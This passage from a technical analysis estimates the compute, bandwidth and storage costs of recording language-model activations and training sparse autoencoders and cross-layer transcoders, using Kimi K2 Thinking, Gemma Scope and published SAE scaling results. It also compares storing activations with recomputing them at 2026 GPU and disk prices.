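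The models recorded in that study were all far smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking, but bandwidth may well be a bigger problem for small models. Qwen3-4B uses about 22,000 weights for every byte of residual stream it produces, and Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 37,000. The larger model therefore does more computation for each byte that has to be copied out.

Benchmarks of this kind can understate how much a long recording would slow a model. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a comparison by the makers of DMI-Lib, reports that their tool slowed Qwen3-4B by 2.7 percent at the largest batch size, while vLLM's built-in feature slowed it by 41.7 percent and captured about a thirteenth as much data. The test did not include the overhead of permanent storage. At the reported speed of 23,995 tokens per second, and at 2 bytes per value, DMI-Lib would have captured about 59 GB per second,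 almost twice what the PCIe 4.0 connection of the A100 GPU in the test can carry. Much of the data therefore probably stayed in the GPU's buffer during the measurement or never left the GPU.

### Recording while the model writes

Recording moves much less data during decode than during prefill, but it can still slow the model down badly. A decode step consists of many very short calculations, and the time the CPU needs to start each one adds up. Serving programs avoid this delay with CUDA graphs, which store the whole sequence of calculations once so that the GPU can replay it without further instructions. A Python hook runs on the CPU, so it cannot run during the replay, and the server has to go back to starting the calculations one by one. Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs because it only needed prefill.

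Yu and colleagues measured both stages on Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 requests at a time. The table shows how much time each recording method added.

| Method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib without its buffer on the GPU | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in output | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Hugging Face's method doesn't disrupt the computation, but it makes the model wait for each transfer. This causes the most delay in prefill, when there is a lot of data to transfer. In decode, the version of DMI-Lib without the GPU buffer slows the model mainly by disrupting computation, which accounted for about 95 percent of the added time. Moving data accounted for only 5 percent, so a faster PCIe connection would hardly have helped.

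Tools for copying activations are improving quickly. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token at a load of one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds for plain vLLM. That version copied data synchronously and prevented the use of CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that keeps the graphs, and reports only a small slowdown in decode but gives no figure.

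*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows how slow extraction can be with less specialised software. The paper studies how the residual stream moves while a model works through a problem. Eleven models with about 7 to 32 billion weights attempted 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, generally five times each, writing up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The researchers saved activations from only five layers and every tenth token, but generating the text and extracting the activations still took several weeks to months. They say the main reason was saving activations during decode, rather than decode itself. The archive was about 3 TB, less than a tenth of what Goodfire saved in one night.

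The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Goodfire had 80 GPUs and generated no text during its run. Gjølbye and colleagues used three H100s for the larger models and weaker GPUs for the smaller ones, and they don't say how much recording slowed them down. But bandwidth cannot have caused the slowdown, because even for the widest models in the study, recording five layers at every tenth token produces about 5 kB per generated token at 2 bytes per value. A single hard drive could store the data from almost 50,000 generated tokens per second.

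Desai and colleagues recorded every layer of a model during decoding, with the model split across four RTX A6000 GPUs. Their tool saves only the newest token's vectors at each step. The tool is a version of the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to vectors from earlier layers to see what the model would predict at that point. It does this multiplication in one batch after the text is complete, to avoid computing logits at every step.

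With this tool, Llama 3.1 70B generated 2,500 tokens in 125 seconds, or 20 per second. Capturing three sites per layer at that speed produces only about 79 MB of activations per second. Desai and colleagues report a range of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but their detailed results for five models range from about 17 to 28. A caption in the paper still contains a note to replace dummy values, so the averages deserve some caution.

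The paper also reports a speedup of up to 41 times on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, compared with a reimplemented older tool that repeated layers for each prediction and ran at 0.6 tokens per second. Desai and colleagues show that four workstation GPUs are enough to record activations from a 70-billion-weight model. They do not compare their tool with plain generation, so their results don't show how much recording slows the model down.

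Many researchers avoid recording activations during decode. They generate the text on a fast server, save only the text, and then feed it back to the model as a prompt, recording activations on that second run. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of when reasoning models decide to use a tool, collected its activations this way. The method works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which are the same in both runs. It is also the natural way to get activations for generated text from vLLM's built-in feature, which saves them only for the prompt.

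A replay, like any repeated run, can match the original exactly only if the software stays the same. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether a model's code is correct, generated text with vLLM and replayed it with Transformers. The two programs produced small but significant differences in token probabilities, so the recorded activations were close but not identical to those that produced the original answer.

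## Why is it already expensive to train a sparse autoencoder on one layer?

Goodfire copied 3 billion vectors out of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. Training adds a separate cost, which depends mainly on how many latents the SAE has and how many tokens it trains on. Researchers have reasons to want both numbers to be large.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

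An SAE takes in one activation vector x, here a residual stream vector of 7,168 numbers, and tries to output the same vector. In between, it has to express the vector with only a few of its latents, the directions it has learned. Google DeepMind writes the two halves of the network, the encoder and the decoder, as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, W_enc, and adds a list of constants, which gives one number for each latent. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent (a column of W_dec with 7,168 entries) by the latent's number in f, then adds the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction x̂. If 64 of a million latents are active, this sum includes 64 of the million directions.

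Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without a limit like this, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every vector, too many for anyone to interpret.

Laboratories limit the number of active latents in different ways. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, penalised the sum of the latents' values, which also makes the active latents too small. Google DeepMind instead penalised the number of active latents and used a σ that sets every value below a threshold to zero, with the threshold learned for each latent. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used no penalty. Its σ, called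 TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

### Billions of vectors in random order

A latent learns mostly from the tokens on which it is active, and those are rare. In an SAE with 1,048,576 (2^20) latents and 64 active at a time, the average latent is active on one token in 16,384. Three billion tokens would give it about 183,000 examples, but a latent for a rare concept that is active once in 10 million tokens would get only 300. Templeton and colleagues also found that an SAE generally has to be larger to have a latent for a rarer concept, so finding rare concepts takes more latents as well as more text.

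The SAE also has to receive the vectors in random order. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have similar activations, so an SAE that read the vectors in the order the model produced them would train on one document at a time. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) says that shuffling is meant to stop SAEs from learning spurious patterns that depend on the order.

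Shuffling is easy if the data fit in memory. By the time Anthropic was working on *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, it had 100 TB of data, made up of 100 billion vectors of 1 kB each. A vector from Kimi K2 Thinking is about 14 times as large. Anthropic's program generated a random order and divided the output among many jobs. The program had been quick to write, but each job had to read all 100 TB to pick out its own share, and a shuffle eventually took days.

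Anthropic replaced it with a shuffle in several passes:

1. The dataset is divided among N jobs. Each job reads only its own part, shuffles it in memory, and deals it out into K files.
2. The first files from all the jobs together contain the vectors for the first 1/K of the final order. The second files contain the next 1/K, and so on. One huge shuffle has become K smaller ones.
3. If a smaller shuffle fits in one machine's memory, a job finishes it there. Otherwise it goes through another pass.

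In Anthropic's example, each job holds 100 GB in memory and writes a hundred files of 1 GB. One pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB, so the 100 TB dataset needs three passes. Each pass reads and writes the whole dataset once, for a total of 600 TB read and written. A hundred jobs using the old method would have read 10,000 TB.

For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind shuffled the vectors only within buckets of about a million. A bucket for Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has a width of 3,584, takes up about 14 GB, so it fits in the memory of an ordinary server. The company suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not check this systematically.

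### The arithmetic for one layer

An SAE with a million latents on Kimi K2 Thinking's residual stream has an encoder matrix with 7,168 × 1,048,576 weights and a decoder matrix of the same size. Together they have about 15 billion weights, so an SAE for one layer would be larger than many language models.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the program also has to work out how each weight should change. If n is the number of latents and d the width, the cost per token is

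6 × 2 × n × d = 6 × 15 billion ≈ 9.0 × 10^10 operations

Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion weights for each token, so its own forward pass takes about 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10^10 operations, ignoring the attention scores. Training the SAE on a token takes about 40 percent more than that. The two costs are equal when the SAE has

n = 32 billion / (6 × 7,168) ≈ 744,000 latents

Training on 3 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^20 operations. An H200 can do nearly 10^15 operations a second in BF16. At half that speed, the job would take about 150 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on one eight-GPU server. Goodfire's recording run needed fewer operations but took about 480 GPU-hours, because running a huge model with many experts uses hardware much less efficiently than doing two big matrix multiplications. Collecting the data may well take longer than one training run.

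One GPU does not have enough memory, though. Adam, the usual training method, stores two running averages for each weight, along with the weight itself and its gradient (the direction and size of the change it needs). In FP32, these four numbers take 16 bytes per weight, or 240 GB in total, but an H200 has only 141 GB of memory.

A university group can easily train smaller SAEs. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes SAEs with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on 500 million tokens with a single GPU. Training an SAE of that size on Llama takes about 6.4 × 10^9 operations per token, less than half of what the model's forward pass takes.

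Operation counts predict training time only roughly at best. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training an SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B took about 116 GPU-hours on A100s. Training an SAE for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same text and the same ratio of latents to model width, took about 352 GPU-hours.

Researchers rarely train just one SAE on a layer, because nobody knows in advance how sparse it should be. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, typically trained 36 SAEs per model, with six levels of sparsity for each of six layers.

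### Skipping the zeros

Most of the arithmetic above is multiplication by zero. If 64 of 1,048,576 latents are active, a dense decoder still multiplies the other 1,048,512 columns by zero and adds the results.

A training step takes six multiplications of about the same size, one each for the encoder's and decoder's outputs and four for the gradients. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that handle only the active latents, which removes nearly all the compute for the decoder's output and three of the gradients. The remaining gradient is for a constant that the encoder subtracts from its input. They sum over the batch before multiplying, so this gradient needs one multiplication per batch instead of one per token.

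Only the encoder's output must still be computed densely, because finding the 64 largest latents requires computing all million. The saving is therefore at most a factor of six. In the Kimi K2 Thinking example, that would reduce training to 1.5 × 10^10 operations per token, less than a quarter of the model's forward pass.

Gao and colleagues found that the encoder took up much of the computation and that its output before TopK took up much of the memory. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents, and most of their experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens. For that SAE, a batch of this size produces 2.2 trillion values, or 4.4 TB at 2 bytes each, before TopK discards nearly all of them. They split the SAE 512 ways and say that a naive implementation would have been up to ten times slower at that scale.

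The obvious next step is to compute only part of the encoder. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both suggest doing this with a mixture of experts, the design that lets Kimi K2 Thinking use only a small part of its weights for each token.

### What a larger budget buys

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained SAEs on a single layer of a commercial model and measured how the results improved with more compute. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They measured the normalised error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average vector. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues fitted the best error for a given budget as

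L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute for the SAE as a fraction of the compute for GPT-4's pretraining, the main stage in which the model learned from text. The exponent is very small. Halving the part of the error that compute can reduce takes about 3,800 times as much compute. With a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the formula gives an error of 0.24. With all of it, far outside the range of the experiments, the formula still gives about 0.15.

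The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain however much compute was used. It surprised the researchers, since a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. Their best guess is that activations include some unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on random vectors, adding latents reduced the error far more slowly than it did on activations of the same width from GPT-2 small, a much older model.

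They also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65. The cost per token is proportional to n, so the total cost of training to that point grows as

n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

Training a sparse autoencoder with twice as many latents takes about three times as much compute, and training one with ten times as many takes about 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues note that this trend has to break eventually, because each latent gets less data as the number of latents grows. Sparse autoencoders for larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but ran out of compute before the error leveled off.

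These experiments used snippets of only 64 tokens, which the researchers say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Vectors from later in a text are also harder to reconstruct, so SAEs for long documents may need to be even larger.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the feed-forward layer. The loss fell roughly as a power of the training compute. With more compute, the lowest loss came from increasing the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps.

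Many of those latents were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, leaving it with about 12 million live latents. The encoder still does as much arithmetic for a dead latent as for a live one.

Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent in their SAE with 16 million latents, leaving it with more working latents than Anthropic's much larger SAE. They initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. The extra term increased compute by only about 10 percent. The compute needed per working latent therefore depends a lot on the training method, and estimates based on early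 SAEs may be too high for later ones.

### From one layer to every layer

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) was the first of these large projects to cover whole models. It trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream. It also trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 27B. Each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, depending on its size.

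The company stored every value in 32 bits. For one site in Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens, the space is

8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 TB

which is the "about 100 TiB" that Google DeepMind reports (a tebibyte, TiB, is about 10 percent larger than a terabyte). All sites in both smaller models came to about 17 PiB. Longer runs for the largest SAEs, the 27B model, and a reserve of extra tokens account for the rest of the 20 PiB. Keeping the data on disk let the researchers train many SAEs on the same vectors without running Gemma again each time.

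Reading the stored vectors back fast enough was also difficult. During training, an SAE for Gemma 2 9B reads 14 kB per token, while a language model reads only a few bytes because each token is stored as a number in a vocabulary. In Google DeepMind's example, an SAE with 131,000 latents processed a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU v3 chips. That is 91,000 vectors per second, or 8 billion tokens in about a day. This rate requires reading 1.3 GB per second, consistent with the company's statement that a single SAE needs more than 1 GiB per second. At least five ordinary hard drives would have to read continuously to keep up.

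Smaller SAEs make this worse because they finish each batch sooner and so need data faster. Google DeepMind solved this by setting up shared servers that read the vectors for one site into a buffer, from which several training jobs took their batches. If a job crashed or fell behind, the servers read the data again for it.

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each sparsity level is counted separately. Google DeepMind used more than 20 percent as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so 20 percent is about 6 × 10^22, enough to train about 230 dense SAEs like the one calculated above for Kimi K2 Thinking.

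Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 PB of data and trained over a trillion SAE weights and related parameters. That is nearly five times as much data as for Gemma Scope, even though the largest of the five Gemma 3 models covered by Gemma Scope 2 has only 27 billion weights.

Even for Kimi K2 Thinking, storing activations from three sites in every layer over 8 billion tokens as 32-bit values would take about 42 PB, less than half of what Gemma Scope 2 used. Gemma Scope 2 covers several models, most of them in both a version trained only on general text and a version tuned for chat.

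Other developers now train SAEs for every layer too, though usually smaller ones. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all the layers of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion weights, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer. Its widest SAEs for all 40 layers of the largest model have about 21 billion weights in total, compared with 15 billion in the one-layer example for Kimi K2 Thinking. For the largest open models, public SAEs cover only a few sites. Goodfire trained two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, and in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* called them the first public SAEs for any model of that scale.

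Training a separate SAE for each layer multiplies the number of weights and the training compute by the number of layers. For Kimi K2 Thinking, 61 SAEs with a million latents each would have 917 billion weights, almost as many as the model itself. Training them would take 5.5 × 10^12 operations per token, about 86 times as many as the model's forward pass. Only the forward pass doesn't have to be repeated for each SAE, because one pass supplies the vectors for all 61.

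### Latents that span several layers

Separate SAEs analyze each layer independently. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models often spread one feature over several layers, since it makes little difference in training which layer computes the feature. Each of those layers' SAEs would then find part of the feature.

A cross-layer transcoder tries to solve this. Each latent reads the residual stream just before the feed-forward block of one layer, and helps to predict the output of that block and of the feed-forward blocks in all later layers. A latent in layer 1 of a 61-layer model therefore needs 61 decoder directions, a latent in layer 2 needs 60, and one in the last layer needs a single direction. The number of decoder matrices for L layers is

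L(L + 1)/2

which is 1,891 for 61 layers. The table shows what this would mean for Kimi K2 Thinking with a million latents per layer. The last column assumes that sparse routines remove everything except the encoders' output.

| What someone trains | Weights | Operations per token, dense | Operations per token, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for one layer | 15 billion | 9.0 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^10 |
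| Separate SAEs for all 61 layers | 917 billion | 5.5 × 10^12 | 0.9 × 10^12 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for all 61 layers | 14.7 trillion | 8.8 × 10^13 | 0.9 × 10^12 |

The Gemma Scope 2 technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the transcoder's weights and naive operation count both grow with the square of the number of layers. A variant of Gao's sparse routines reduced the growth in operations to roughly linear, but the weights still had to be stored, so the team split the decoders over many chips. Each training batch also grows in proportion to the number of layers, because the transcoder needs the vectors from every layer for the same token at the same time.

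To save training time, McDougall and colleagues started from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. They went through the layers in order and took some latents from each, skipping any that closely resembled a latent from an earlier layer. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the larger models, they used crosscoders, which are similar but take less compute, and covered just four layers.

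A developer could also make the cross-layer transcoder smaller by giving it fewer latents. Spreading one million latents over all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking would reduce it to about 240 billion weights, but each layer would then have only about 17,000 latents, roughly as many as the smallest SAEs in Gemma Scope.

### All the features in all the layers

Templeton and colleagues did not think they had found close to all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They considered this untenable and called for significantly more efficient algorithms.

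The paper gives no calculation for this, but we can make a rough one for Kimi K2 Thinking from the figures above. Training 61 dense SAEs with a million latents each on 3 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. Pretraining takes about six operations per active weight per token, so it took about 1.9 × 10^24 operations if the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible number for its size. Training the 61 SAEs would therefore take less than 1 percent as many operations as pretraining.

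If each layer needed 100 million latents instead of a million, training the SAEs would take about 2,000 times as much compute, or 17 times as much as pretraining. This assumes that compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of latents, as it does on GPT-4. Sparse routines might reduce the total to about three times the pretraining compute. The SAEs would have 92 trillion weights and train on about 60 billion tokens. Storing the residual stream at all layers for those tokens would take 52 PB.

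If the shortfall were only a factor of 10, dense training would take around 40 percent as much compute as pretraining. So the Anthropic researchers' conclusion depends on their guess about how many features are missing, which nobody has measured. The estimate is probably low in one respect, because it starts from 3 billion tokens for a million latents, while Google DeepMind used 16 billion for its SAEs of that size.

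### Does a better reconstruction mean better latents?

The scaling laws measure reconstruction error and sparsity, which are easy to compute, but researchers want latents that represent something meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE can do perfectly on both measures without finding any structure. With unlimited latents, it could have one for every possible vector and reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent.

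A low error can also accompany a large drop in performance. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, then ran the rest of the model. The modified GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the SAE preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance by a common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the whole vector to zero. Setting the vector to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

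Finding out what the latents respond to is another large task. Anthropic's pipeline used 100 million tokens and millions of latents. Each job took a slice of the tokens and a slice of the latents, and recorded where each latent was most active, plus a random sample of the places where it was active. Other jobs merged these lists. The pipeline then needed the activations of the tokens around every example, which were scattered across the dataset, so Anthropic added another pass through the data to sort them into files.

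Usually a language model then writes a description of each latent, and researchers score how well the description predicts where the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the SAEs for the trained and random models got similar scores for both descriptions and reconstructions. A control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared scored close to chance.

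The results from random models don't show that SAEs find nothing. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in scores between trained and random versions of a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. The latents also differed in a way that the standard scores don't measure. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things.

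Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on a model with random weights. This takes little compute or storage for a small model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it would mean running a trillion-parameter model with random weights over the same text, saving another 43 TB of activations for the one layer, and training a second SAE only as a baseline.

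## Can recomputing or compressing activations avoid the storage bill?

The text and the weights determine every activation, so a research group can delete the stored activations and run the model again when it needs them. Or it can keep them in fewer bytes.

### Three bytes per token

Kimi K2 Thinking has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each one can be identified with 18 bits, which rounds up to 3 bytes. Storing the residual stream after each of the 61 layers takes 874,496 bytes per token, almost 300,000 times as much. The IDs of the 3 billion tokens that Goodfire used would take 9 GB. Recomputing the activations also requires the model's weights, which take about a terabyte at one byte per weight, but one copy is enough for any amount of text.

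The saving is largest for commercial traffic. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would take 9.6 PB at 3 bytes each, less than half the size of the Gemma Scope recording. The residual stream for those tokens would take 2.8 ZB. Text is cheap to store at any scale, so the expense is in rerunning the model.

### Storage prices against GPU prices

Suppose a group has recorded some activations and will need them again r times. Keeping them costs

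p × S × t

where p is the price of storage per terabyte per month, S is the size in terabytes and t is the number of months. Recomputing them costs

C × r

where C is the cost of running the model over the text once. The two costs are equal when

t = (C × r) / (p × S)

The group should store the data if it needs them for less time than this, and recompute them if it needs them for longer.

C depends on GPU rental prices, which the table shows in dollars per GPU-hour. The middle column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the last from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, which lists the cloud company Nebius's on-demand GPU prices.

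| GPU | Implied market price, 28 November 2026 | Nebius, from 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 |

Other measures differ from both columns. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives $7.19 for a B300, a third less than the implied price. For the H100 in October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

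Goodfire does not name its GPUs, but H200s are a plausible guess, since serving the similar Kimi K2.5 takes at least eight of them. At $6 an hour, Goodfire's 480 GPU-hours would cost $2,880, or 96 cents per million tokens. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Andreessen Horowitz figures showing that H200 rents rose 160 percent over the first part of 2026, so the same run would have cost less than half as much in January. Rents may fall again, as Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX is offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5.

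The estimates below use $20 per terabyte per month for cloud storage, close to what large providers have long charged for their standard service, and $2 for disks that a group owns. Kretzschmar's *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (2026) found that a consumer hard drive now costs $27.50 per terabyte, and the price comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* implies about $40 per terabyte for an enterprise drive. Over five years, $40 is 67 cents a month, and servers, electricity and spare capacity might triple that to about $2.

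The next table shows how long a group could store the data before storage cost as much as one more run. It assumes that all the data compress as well as Goodfire's single layer did, from 43 TB to 33 TB.

| What the group stores, for 3 billion tokens | Size | Cloud storage | Own disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 33 TB | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| Residual stream after all 61 layers | 2,010 TB | 2.1 days | 21 days |
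| All 61 layers plus the neurons | 7,190 TB | 14 hours | 6 days |

One forward pass computes every layer, so C hardly changes when a group needs activations from more layers, while S grows with each layer stored. Storage therefore suits a group that studies one layer for months, and recomputation suits a group that occasionally looks at the whole model.

The more often a group reuses the data, the better storage compares with recomputing. Recomputing the data ten more times over 90 days costs $28,800, while storing one layer in the cloud for those 90 days costs about $2,000. Storing all 61 layers costs about $121,000 in the cloud, four times as much as recomputing, but only $12,000 on the group's own disks.

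A run can also stop early. To get the residual stream after layer 20, the group needs to run only the first 20 of the 61 layers. That cuts the compute to about a third and the time from 131 days to about 43.

Rerunning a month of Google's traffic once on a model like Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $3.1 billion, at 96 cents per million tokens. Storing the uncompressed residual stream from that traffic in the cloud for a month would cost $56 billion. An operator that has kept the text can rerun only the conversations it wants to study, and rerunning one in 10,000 would cost about $310,000.

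### Is storage ten times cheaper?

Google DeepMind calculated for Gemma Scope that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. It expected this to hold in general, although the exact numbers would depend on the model and infrastructure. One more run of Kimi K2 Thinking costs $2,880, so storage would have to cost no more than $288 to be ten times cheaper.

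| What the group stores | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, own disks | $22 | $220 |
| One layer, cloud storage | $220 | $2,200 |
| All 61 layers, own disks | $1,340 | $13,400 |
| All 61 layers, cloud storage | $13,400 | $134,000 |

The rule holds for one layer stored on the group's own disks or briefly in the cloud. It fails in all four cases when all 61 layers are stored, and in three of them storage costs more than the rerun.

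Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the rule came from, is a harder test. One of its vectors takes 14,336 bytes in 32-bit format, the same as one of Kimi K2 Thinking's in 16-bit format, but takes less than a third of the computation to produce. Running 8 billion tokens through Gemma takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. An H100 would need about 100 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed, or about 360 hours at the 11 percent that Goodfire's run implies for an H200. At $2.95 an hour, the run would cost about $300 to $1,100.

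Storing the resulting 115 TB for ten days costs about $770 in the cloud and $77 on owned disks. At today's prices, the rule therefore holds for Gemma at best when the activations are stored briefly on owned disks and the forward pass is inefficient. After 100 days on owned disks, the two costs are roughly equal.

Google DeepMind gives no details of its calculation, but several things could explain the difference. It used 32-bit precision in all its experiments, and running Gemma that way takes several times as long as in BF16. It also pays its own costs for disks rather than cloud prices. Disks were cheaper in 2024, when Kretzschmar paid $249.99 for a drive that now costs $549.99. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the doubling of drive prices to demand from AI data centres.

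Google DeepMind also stored the data so that it could keep trying new settings. It says generating activations as needed would be better if disk space or reading speed were limited, or if the researchers knew in advance exactly which settings they wanted, because every SAE could then train on the same forward pass. The r in the formula counts runs of the model, so generating activations for 36 SAEs takes one run if a group plans them together and 36 if it plans them one at a time.

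### How many reuses does it take?

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by time instead of money. CLT-Forge is an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, which need activations from every layer at once. The paper measured how fast training data arrived when the model computed activations on the spot and when they were read from disk.

Reading from disk was the fastest, but writing the cache first takes extra time, which is wasted if the training run uses each activation only once. Caching becomes faster than recomputing once the run has used each activation several times, and it reaches that point sooner when more machines write the cache in parallel, each processing its own share of the text. An earlier library from the research group EleutherAI computes all activations during training instead of caching them.

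The paper's example is a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 300 million tokens. For such a small model, a forward pass over the text takes less than two GPU-hours even at a tenth of an H100's peak speed, or about $5, while storing the 4 TB compressed cache in the cloud would cost $80 a month. But training took 17 hours on eight H100s, which together cost about $24 an hour. If those GPUs have to wait for activations, each hour of waiting costs more than storing the cache for a week. A group with spare disk space and busy GPUs may therefore be right to store activations that would be cheap to recompute.

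### Saving only some of the layers

A group could also save the residual stream after a few layers and recompute the rest, since the residual stream after one layer is enough to compute everything after it. For Kimi K2 Thinking, saving it after layers 20 and 40 would take 66 TB compressed. To recompute any other layer, the group would then run at most 21 layers, about a third of a full run, starting from the embedding for the first 20 layers and from the nearest earlier saved layer for the rest.

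Saving the residual stream after every layer takes 2 PB, but the group can then compute the neurons or attention scores in any layer by running that layer alone. If every layer takes the same time to run, running one over the whole corpus takes about 8 GPU-hours, or $47. Storing the neurons for all layers would take another 5 PB.

### Will the second run give the same numbers?

A second run with different hardware, kernels or batch size may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. In FP32, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two ones first and then the large number gives 16,777,218. In a mixture-of-experts model, even a tiny rounding difference can change which expert runs if the router gives two experts almost equal scores.

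An exact replay therefore also needs a log of the settings that Cankaya had to match, including the batch sizes. The log is small, but the operator also has to keep the old software working and the old hardware available, which gets harder over the years.

An operator can replay a generated answer cheaply by feeding it back as a prompt, but Qin and colleagues found that prefill and decode can give slightly different numbers for the same token. For an exact match, the operator may have to generate the answer step by step again, in batches of the original size. Filler text can stand in for other users' requests, since their contents made no difference in Cankaya's tests. Regenerating the answer costs considerably more than prefill. As a rough guide, Moonshot charges five times as much for Kimi K3's output as for uncached input.

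With LMSYS's batch-independent version of SGLang, the operator doesn't need to log batch sizes, but the slowdown of about 34 percent adds about 33 cents to a cost of 96 cents per million tokens. Those 33 cents would pay to store one layer's uncompressed activations in the cloud for five weeks, or those of all 61 layers for less than a day. A company that wanted the option to inspect any layer later would therefore pay much less for deterministic serving than for storage.

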